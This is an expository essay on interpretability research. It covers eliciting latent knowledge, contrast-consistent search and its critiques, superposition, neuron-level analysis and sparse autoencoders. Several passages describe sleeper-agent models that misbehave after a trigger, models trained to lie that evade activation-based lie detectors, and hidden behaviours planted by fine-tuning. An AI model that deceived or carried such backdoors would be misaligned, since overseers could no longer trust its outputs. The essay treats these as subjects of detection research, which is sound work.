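Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case. They treated the search as a game in which one player proposes a way to train the reporter and the other describes a situation where it would fail. The Alignment Research Center then opened the game to the public, and according to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The contributors listed there include Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had also commented on the original report.

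One prizewinning idea came from Sam Marks. In his example, a thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The thief does this faster at each attempt, until at the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. A direct translator would answer almost the same way about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator would switch from "no" to "yes". Training could penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's activations barely change. The Center replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would barely change the activations but would reverse the meaning, so a direct translator's answers would jump too. The Center had a similar counterexample for every main family of proposals.

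### Looking for answers that contradict each other

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues studied the same problem through experiments on existing models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels and relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The researchers turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true. Calling these probabilities p(yes) and p(no), the loss for one question is the sum of two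 terms:

consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term penalises that.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
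| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). In the first row, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

The last two rows give opposite answers with the same perfect loss, so the method can sort statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test questions and kept the better one. This uses a little information from the labels, and it means CCS could never score below 50%. They also outlined a way to identify the true group without labels, using statements joined with "and".

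They tested six models on ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, news and encyclopedia topics, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, questions about a passage, and common sense. The comparison that matters most is with prompting, in which the model simply answers the question. The researchers calibrated these answers so that each of the two options came up half the time. The averages leave out the sixth model, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. These are the percentages of correct answers:

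| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated prompting | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Largest direction of difference | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Probe trained with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS beat prompting by four points on average, and its accuracy varied about half as much between wordings of the prompt. It was surprising that a method without labels worked at all. But nearly two thirds of the gain came from one model, T5, which did badly when prompted. The result in the third row also weakens the case for the theory. The method used there subtracts the activations of one statement in each pair from those of the other and finds the direction along which the differences vary most. It ignores logical consistency and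 still came within about a point of CCS, so most of CCS's accuracy probably came from using pairs of statements.

The original aim was to find the truth even when a model says something false, and the closest result came from prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. These prompts reduced UnifiedQA's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, Burns and colleagues noted that the model behaved similarly when the opening questions had correct answers, so the unusual format may have confused it more than the false answers did. They did not test CCS on models that were lying.

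Effective altruist funding supported this work through Collin Burns's Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, and Burns and his coauthors thanked Paul Christiano in the paper for discussing its longer-term importance. In a companion post on how the paper fits into a wider plan for AI alignment, Burns (2022) argued that methods without labels scale better than methods that need them, and might recover beliefs that go beyond what people know.

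### Bananas, sheds and Alice

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss does not single out knowledge. They proved that a probe can achieve a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 for every question that mentions cats, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be zero, although it would answer that cats are birds and that dogs are not mammals.

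A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that sorts them that way with exactly the same loss. To prove this, Farquhar and colleagues first corrected a small bias in the original formula, which treated high and low probabilities differently.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. That depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, so the team ran experiments on film reviews. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both statements in each pair, then ran the statements through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

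A probe that only detected "Banana" could not do this with a low loss, because both statements in a pair end with the same word and would get the same probability. The probe has to respond to a combination, for example by giving a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". Even this odd combination was evidently easy to find in the activations.

In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. This resembles the human simulator in the vault example, since the probes tracked someone else's belief. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

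Their third test avoided that problem. Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies but were still correct on other topics. The simpler methods without a consistency loss were less affected.

The effect also appeared without any planted distraction. On questions about common misconceptions, Chinchilla's activations gave better results when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. Labels make it possible to see which prompt works better, but the method is meant for cases where there are none.

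Burns had hoped that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so that people could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be many. To predict internet text, a model has to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own. Adding more rules of logic would exclude features that track irrelevant words, such as "banana" and "shed", but probably not features that track other people's beliefs. This is a strong argument against the idea that consistency identifies knowledge, though Farquhar and colleagues still thought that comparing paired statements could be useful.

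The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They tested CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which was trained on labelled statements, and found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". CCS sometimes picked out features that had nothing to do with truth. The paper also argued that such methods would probably fail even if language models do have beliefs because, for instance, what most people believe can satisfy the same rules as what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann did not think the search was meaningless, though, because they thought the usual arguments that language models cannot have beliefs were mistaken. The movement's money paid for some of this criticism as well as the method. Open Philanthropy partly supported Levinstein, and the Long-Term Future Fund partly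 supported Herrmann.

Burns continued to work on learning without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, reported a new method that did about as well as training on human labels for common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness. The method trains the model to draw out its skills, so its success doesn't show that anyone can find a truth direction in the activations.

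### Probes trained on known truths

The alternative is to train the probe on labeled examples and test whether it still works on unlabeled ones. Samuel Marks, probably the same person who won the vault prize, and Max Tegmark did this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They found that true and false statements form a linear pattern in a model's activations, then changed the activations along the directions they had found to test whether the model used those directions.

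*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) built a small version of the vault problem. It gave models extra training to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still find the right answer, especially in the middle layers. The best probe, trained on labeled pairs of statements like those used for CCS, recovered 89% of the gap in performance between prompts where the model answered truthfully and prompts where it did not. Probes trained on easy questions also worked on harder ones, as a solution to the vault problem would require. But a model that answers wrongly when it sees a keyword is a much simpler case than one that understands things people do not.

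A probe for hidden behaviour did even better. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment from 2024 by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly only after a trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2024. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the average activations for one from those for the other:

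detector direction = average activations for "yes" − average activations for "no"

The further a new input's activations pointed along this direction, the higher its suspicion score. A randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time, even though neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the data used to build the probe. But MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the two kinds of input differed so much that many other directions would also have separated them. The probe may therefore have detected some difference between the inputs rather than danger itself.

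Lie detectors are harder to test, because researchers have to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie?* found that most existing test models do not meet this standard, and introduced 13 new ones whose written reasoning shows the belief they contradict. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations became much less accurate when the model had been trained to lie. The detectors were not good enough to support confident claims that a model is lying, though they might be useful alongside other methods.

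A working truth probe would also miss some deception, because it detects only false statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

One way to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds is amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the probe's direction from the activations and look for a change in the model's behaviour. If h is the vector of activations and w the probe's direction, the new vector is:

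h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

For example, if the activation h is (3, 1) and the probe's direction w is (1, 1), then h · w is 4 and w · w is 2. Subtracting 4/2 × (1, 1) from h leaves (1, −1), whose product with w is zero, so the probe can no longer read anything from it. If the model then does worse at a task that needs the information, it was probably using that direction. If its performance doesn't change, the model may have another copy of the information, much as the circuit for choosing names has backup heads. Removing a direction can also damage other information that shares it.

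A second check copies only the part of the activations along the probe's direction from one input into another. Suppose a probe separates true statements from false ones. If copying this part from a true statement makes the model treat a false one as true, the model uses the information along that direction. Barez and colleagues recommend such tests before claiming that a probe explains a model's behaviour. They accept probes without such tests for raising an alarm, where the probe only needs to detect the problem.

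### Putting activations into words

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. Newer methods use a language model to describe activations, so that people can ask about anything. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no extra training. Researchers write a prompt that repeats several items, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". While the model processes the question mark, they replace its activations with the ones they want to read. The model then tends to continue the pattern by naming what those activations represent.

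This can do more than the lenses, because the model itself turns the activations into text. But the model was never trained to receive activations from elsewhere, so it may lose or distort some of the information.

LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains one model to read another's activations. The researchers give the model they want to study an instruction, such as to show a brief sense of triumphant hubris in its next reply, and save its activations. They then train a second model, the decoder, to answer questions about those activations. In this example, the decoder should mention self-assured victory when asked how the assistant writes its responses. Another language model writes the instructions, questions and answers, so it is easy to produce many examples.

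If the training examples are too similar, the decoder may memorise which answers go with which activations. Activation oracles and predictive concept decoders, two successors that Barez and colleagues date to 2026, use more varied training data to reduce this problem.

A decoder can answer correctly without reading anything hidden. Activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, so a decoder can reconstruct the text and guess the rest, as a person could by reading the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this shortcut to be severe and common in existing decoders. Researchers can test for it by giving a similar model only the text and checking whether it answers equally well. For a more demanding test, they can ask the decoder about something absent from the text, such as a habit the model being studied acquired in training.

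## Why one neuron can carry several features

A probe can read a direction that runs across hundreds of neurons, so it can work even when those neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons were a bigger problem for research on circuits, which depended on giving each neuron a meaning. Chris Olah's team had guessed in 2020 that networks mix features because they have more features than neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network can represent more features than it has neurons, using networks small enough for the researchers to see where every feature went.

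The team worked at Anthropic and Harvard, so the paper's main link to effective altruism is again Anthropic's early investors. Two of the 16 authors, Roger Grosse and Martin Wattenberg, also had Open Philanthropy grants for university research on interpretability.

### A network that has to compress

The network receives n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, each standing for one feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the n numbers into a narrow layer h of only m numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

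h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i in the narrow layer. Training adjusts W and the biases b so that the output x′ comes close to the input, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This set-up assumes that there are more features than neurons, that some features matter more than others, and that most are absent most of the time. The last assumption is realistic for language, where, for example, very few tokens refer to Martin Luther King.

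Without the ReLU, the best such a network can do is store the m most important features at right angles and drop the rest, however rare they are. Elhage and colleagues explained why with a formula adapted from earlier work on linear networks:

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features. The second grows as their directions overlap, so that the presence of one feature looks like a small amount of another. Elhage and colleagues called this interference. In a linear network, the harm from interference is always at least as great as the benefit of storing an extra feature. The ReLU changes this because it turns negative interference into zero, at least when only one feature is present.

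In one experiment, a network had five dimensions in which to store 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always present, the network stored only the five most important. As features became rarer, it stored more features than it had dimensions, which is called superposition. At first only the less important features shared dimensions, but eventually all of them did.

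### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single dimension. The network can store them as opposites, with W = (1, −1) and no bias:

| Input | h | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

The network recovers either feature perfectly if the other is absent. When both are present, they partly cancel, and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, here 0.5.

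The benefit of storing two features in one dimension depends on how often they occur together. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. If the network gives the whole dimension to one feature, it loses the second whenever the second appears, and the average squared error is p/3. If it stores them as opposites, it makes errors only when both appear, and the average is p²/3. With p = 0.1, storing them as opposites reduces the error from 0.033 to 0.0033.

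Sharing a neuron loses its advantage when features are common. A positive bias can set the missing feature's output to its average value, which lowers the error of the one-feature solution to p/3 − p²/4. Storing the two features as opposites without a bias then gives a lower error only if p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, and there are no biases, sharing helps only when p is below about 18%, because the interference also damages the more important feature.

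Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training ten networks at each of many settings. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and p from 100% down to 1%. The networks either left out the second feature, used the whole dimension for it, or stored the two features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. They compared this to a phase change such as freezing, because the best solution jumps from one arrangement to another at the point where the two have equal loss.

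Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the case without biases exactly and found that the map was incomplete. When both features are common and important, the best network represents them in the same direction and stores a blend of the two. He also found that one of the transitions was gradual.

### Five features as a pentagon

A network with two dimensions can store five equally important features as the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Suppose only one feature is present, with a value of 1, and there are no biases. Its output is 1. The outputs for its two neighbours are cos 72° = 0.31 each, when they should be 0. The outputs for the two features further away would be cos 144° = −0.81, but the ReLU sets them to 0. The total squared error is 2 × 0.31², or 0.19.

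| Arrangement in two dimensions | Features stored | Average error with one feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 2 | 0.60 |
| Two pairs of opposites | 4 | 0.20 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.19 |

The pentagon's error is only slightly lower than that of the two pairs here, but a small negative bias removes some of the positive interference. With a bias of −0.1 and directions just long enough to bring the correct output back to 1, the pentagon's error falls to about 0.12.

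Two features appearing at once can cause far larger errors. If two corners that aren't neighbours both have the value 1, their outputs fall to 0.19 each, while the absent feature between them gets the strongest output, 0.62. If each feature appears 5% of the time, two or more coincide in only 2.3% of inputs, so the network can tolerate these errors. If each appears half the time, that rises to 81% of inputs, which makes the pentagon useless.

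Trained networks followed this pattern. Given five features of differing importance, a network stored only two when all five were always present. It stored four, as two pairs of opposites, when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

### Regular shapes in larger networks

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

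Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to a length of 1. A feature in a pair of opposites has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and one in a pentagon has D = 1/2.5 = 2/5. The measured values clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposites), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (a twisted cube called a square antiprism). Several of these shapes also solve the old physics problem of how electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel each other.

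The researchers thought parts of this seemed "too elegant to be true", and suspected that the geometry was partly peculiar to their set-up. Their features were independent and equally common, unlike any real features. When some features always occurred together, training tended to put them at right angles, and it put features that never occurred together in opposite directions. If two features occurred together but there was room for only one, the network stored their blend, (a + b)/√2, a result that became important in 2026.

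Superposition also made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a network. This vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. When the directions that represent features overlap, an attacker can disturb one feature by changing many others, but Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much this explains adversarial examples in practice.

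### Computing with shared neurons

None of this involves polysemantic neurons yet, because the axes of the narrow layer have no special meaning. The layer has no ReLU of its own, so one could rotate all its directions, adjust the weights to match, and get a network that behaves identically. A transformer's residual stream is similar. An MLP layer is different because its nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons.

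In a more realistic test, the team added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature ideally needs two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without sharing. When features were common, each neuron served only one. When features appeared a tenth of the time, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and when they appeared one time in a thousand, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

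In between, the neurons for the most important features carried one feature each, while others carried several. Many of these had a large weight for one feature and small weights for the others. Such a neuron seems to carry only one feature if one checks only its strongest activations. Researchers had seen the same thing in real language models.

The weights showed part of the mechanism. One neuron might receive two features with weights of 2 and −½, and pass them on with weights of ½ and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right strength, since 2 × ½ = 1. But the first interferes strongly with the second (2 × 2 = 4), while the second interferes only weakly with the first (½ × ½ = ¼). Another neuron suppresses the second output whenever the first feature is active, and the final ReLU removes the remaining interference.

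Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". Their experiment used absolute value, a very easy function to compute, so it is weak support for such a broad idea. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Hänni and colleagues later proved that superposition can help a network compute efficiently in a more general setting.

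Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the basic results before publication. Redwood's Kshitij Sachan added that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, which is a reason not to expect the thresholds to carry over to real models.

### Older versions of the idea

Much of the idea was already familiar in other fields. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of picture elements, a few of which could be added together to reproduce any small patch of a natural photograph. Their method, sparse coding, produced short edges at different angles, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

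Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics and signal processing, explains why a network can recover features it has compressed. A list of n numbers normally cannot be recovered from fewer than n measurements. But if at most k of the numbers are non-zero, around k log(n/k) measurements are enough, up to a constant factor. For a million features of which 100 are present at once, that is on the order of 900 measurements. The toy network can pack in fewer features than this suggests, because its single ReLU layer is much less powerful than the recovery algorithms used in compressed sensing.

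The closest precedent in language came from Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, who described superposition in word vectors in 2018. They showed that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings, including the garment and the drawn match, and they used sparse coding to recover those meanings.

Superposition is narrower than Hinton's idea of a distributed representation. For example, eight neurons, one for each of four shapes and four colours, could represent 16 coloured shapes in a distributed way with no neuron shared between features. A binary code could tell the 16 apart with only four neurons, but it would fail if two objects appeared at once. Elhage and colleagues added a theory of when a trained network will use a code that carries this risk.

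### Features that are not single directions

All of this assumes that networks represent features as directions, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Word vectors support it, as do the many probes that work using only weighted sums. It also fits how networks are built, because a neuron's weighted sum rises the better its input matches its weights. The next layer can therefore pick out a direction in one step, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to read.

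But some features need more than one direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. A circle takes up two dimensions, and both are needed to identify the day. Moving the activations around the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Other researchers found a similar structure for numbers, in the shape of a helix.

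These exceptions are less serious than they may seem, because a circle sits in a small flat region of activation space and a model can still add it to other features in the usual way. But they do contradict the simpler picture of one direction per feature, which makes it harder to say how many features there are. Elhage and colleagues also had only a working definition of a feature, as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admitted that it was slightly circular.

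### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Victor Lecomte and colleagues proposed that neurons can also take on several meanings by chance. A network starts with random weights, so some neurons happen to favour two features at once, and training can then strengthen both instead of separating them. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), they showed mathematically that this can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features.

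Features could easily share a neuron by chance. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, one would expect about five pairs to share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons would be left unused.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If features share neurons because the network has too little space, preventing this should make the network perform worse. If they share neurons by accident, a better starting point or training method might separate them with little loss of performance. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by penalising hidden activations, which raised the loss. Lecomte's team, however, found that a similar penalty can cause accidental mixing. These results are compatible because a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, which requires more features than dimensions. Finding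 a neuron that responds to both cats and cars doesn't show which explanation applies.

### Signs of superposition in real models

Real networks are harder to judge because nobody has a list of their true features, so Elhage and colleagues relied on patterns their theory would predict. One such pattern is that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. According to the theory, rarer features should share neurons more, and later layers detect higher-level features, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than edges.

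In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked more directly by training probes that could use only a few neurons, to see how many neurons each feature required. In the early layers of language models, they found many features spread over polysemantic neurons, including features for common word pairs such as "social security". Middle layers had neurons dedicated to single high-level features, such as whether a text is in French. The toy networks also contained both kinds of neurons. The findings are fairly good evidence that combinations of neurons carry information that single neurons don't, though they cannot show that shortage of space was the cause.

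In 2025, Yizhou Liu and colleagues linked superposition to scaling laws, the regular way a language model's loss falls as the model grows. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so doubling a model's width halves the interference. Using the same kind of toy network, they found that when superposition is strong, doubling the width also roughly halves the loss, across many mixes of rare and common features. Several families of open language models showed similar overlaps and a similar rate of improvement. The match is suggestive, but other theories of scaling also predict smooth declines in loss.

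By then most researchers accepted that neurons were the wrong unit to study. Many turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to recover the underlying features from the activations.

### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the people behind the original circuits work, re-examined the evidence that he and Olah had found in 2019. He concluded in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread it. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

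*Zoom In* assumed that InceptionV1 spread its car feature over dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second such circuit. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, he also thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the optimised pictures from 2017, which showed a whole cat's face with whiskers.

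Cammarata's new experiments are stronger evidence than his rereading. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. If a shortage of space had made them hard to interpret, they should have stayed that way. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, where the large ones had neurons for particular kinds. The small ones did not combine unrelated things in one neuron.

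Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a language model's neuron as separate "poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though in an older model and with weaker tools. He argues that most apparent mixtures come from a neuron extending its original job to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

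The 90% depends heavily on judgement. Cammarata says it changes with how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which someone could call one thing or three. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

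*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports firmer measurements from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the loss by just 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one clearly dominant role. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish text that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting activations token by token was harder. Simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, and only for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

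Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, the group found that larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of the neurons they have. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Goodfire had also left out a block of neurons that is always on. With that block counted, its method kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. These tests don't measure whether each neuron has a clear meaning.

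### What a neuron adds to the model

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic examined what a neuron contributes, rather than what activates it, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. An MLP neuron adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream, whatever activates it. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to see which words that vector makes more likely, and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

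One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", although its inputs make it look polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

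The "John" neuron also shows a limit of this measure. The program and the evangelist share only a name, so an auditor who sees the neuron active still doesn't know which one the model is dealing with. The lens averages over many positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that noise at some positions corrupts the average. They offered a corrected version.

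Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons have fairly clear outputs is compatible with superposition, because the toy theory doesn't require outputs to be unclear. Cammarata's claim does contradict the theory, or at least its use as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. He says that networks short of space merge related things, whereas in superposition they pack unrelated ones together. The toy networks did both, however. They stored blends when features tended to occur together and weren't too rare, which may be true of kinds of car. His results could therefore mean that real features are more closely related than the independent ones in most of the 2022 experiments.

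If every neuron represented only one feature, there would be more superposition in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, about 459,000 in all, and each neuron adds its vector to a residual stream of just 4,096 dimensions. Unless nearly all of those vectors repeat one another, the stream has to carry far more features than it has dimensions.

The 2026 work mainly casts doubt on the practical conclusion researchers drew from superposition, that they must untangle a network before they can study it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword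 searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model through extra training.

Elhage and colleagues wanted to solve superposition so that they could list every feature of a model and show that none of its circuits deceives people. If neurons are the features, that list already exists. But researchers would still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons act together on a single token, including the few per cent that nobody can interpret yet.

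## Sparse autoencoders and tracing computation with them

Cammarata's advice to study neurons directly went against about three years of practice. From 2023, researchers usually untangled superposition with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set.

### One vector as a sum of a few directions

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list f of feature activations, one for each direction in the set, which researchers call a dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature activation and adds up the results to get x̂, a copy of x:

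f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The columns of D are the directions, and b and c are constants. The dictionary usually has many more directions than x has dimensions. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activation vectors:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term measures how badly the copy matches the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature activations to zero, and λ sets its weight. The directions have a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions to match.

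For example, suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (2.2, 1.6), a dictionary has three directions, and both constants are zero. The numbers and names are made up.

| Feature | Row of E | Total | Activation | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| City | (0, 1.25) | 2 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Sport | (−1, 1) | −0.6 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

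The contributions add up to (2.2, 1.6), so the copy is perfect, and we can now describe the vector as two parts "city" and one part "French text". A mixture of 2.2 parts "French text" and 1.6 parts "sport" would give the same vector, but its activations add up to 3.8 instead of 3, so the first description has the lower penalty.

The penalty also shrinks the activations, because it increases with their size as well as their number. With λ = 0.32, the loss in this example is lowest when the two activations are 0.9 and 1.9, which gives (2.04, 1.52), a reconstruction that is slightly too small. Some later SAEs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations and setting the rest to zero, with no penalty on size.

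Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces numbered directions, which researchers name afterwards by reading the texts that activate each one. The loss doesn't measure whether the directions are meaningful or whether the model uses them, and most of the later disputes about SAEs come from this.

### From BERT to a one-layer transformer

Sparse coding was decades old before anyone tried it on a transformer. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Yann LeCun and Bruno Olshausen, one of the method's inventors, applied it to BERT. They found directions for particular senses of ambiguous words, for sentence patterns and for links between distant parts of a text. They worked at universities and at Facebook, and the project had no evident connection with effective altruism.

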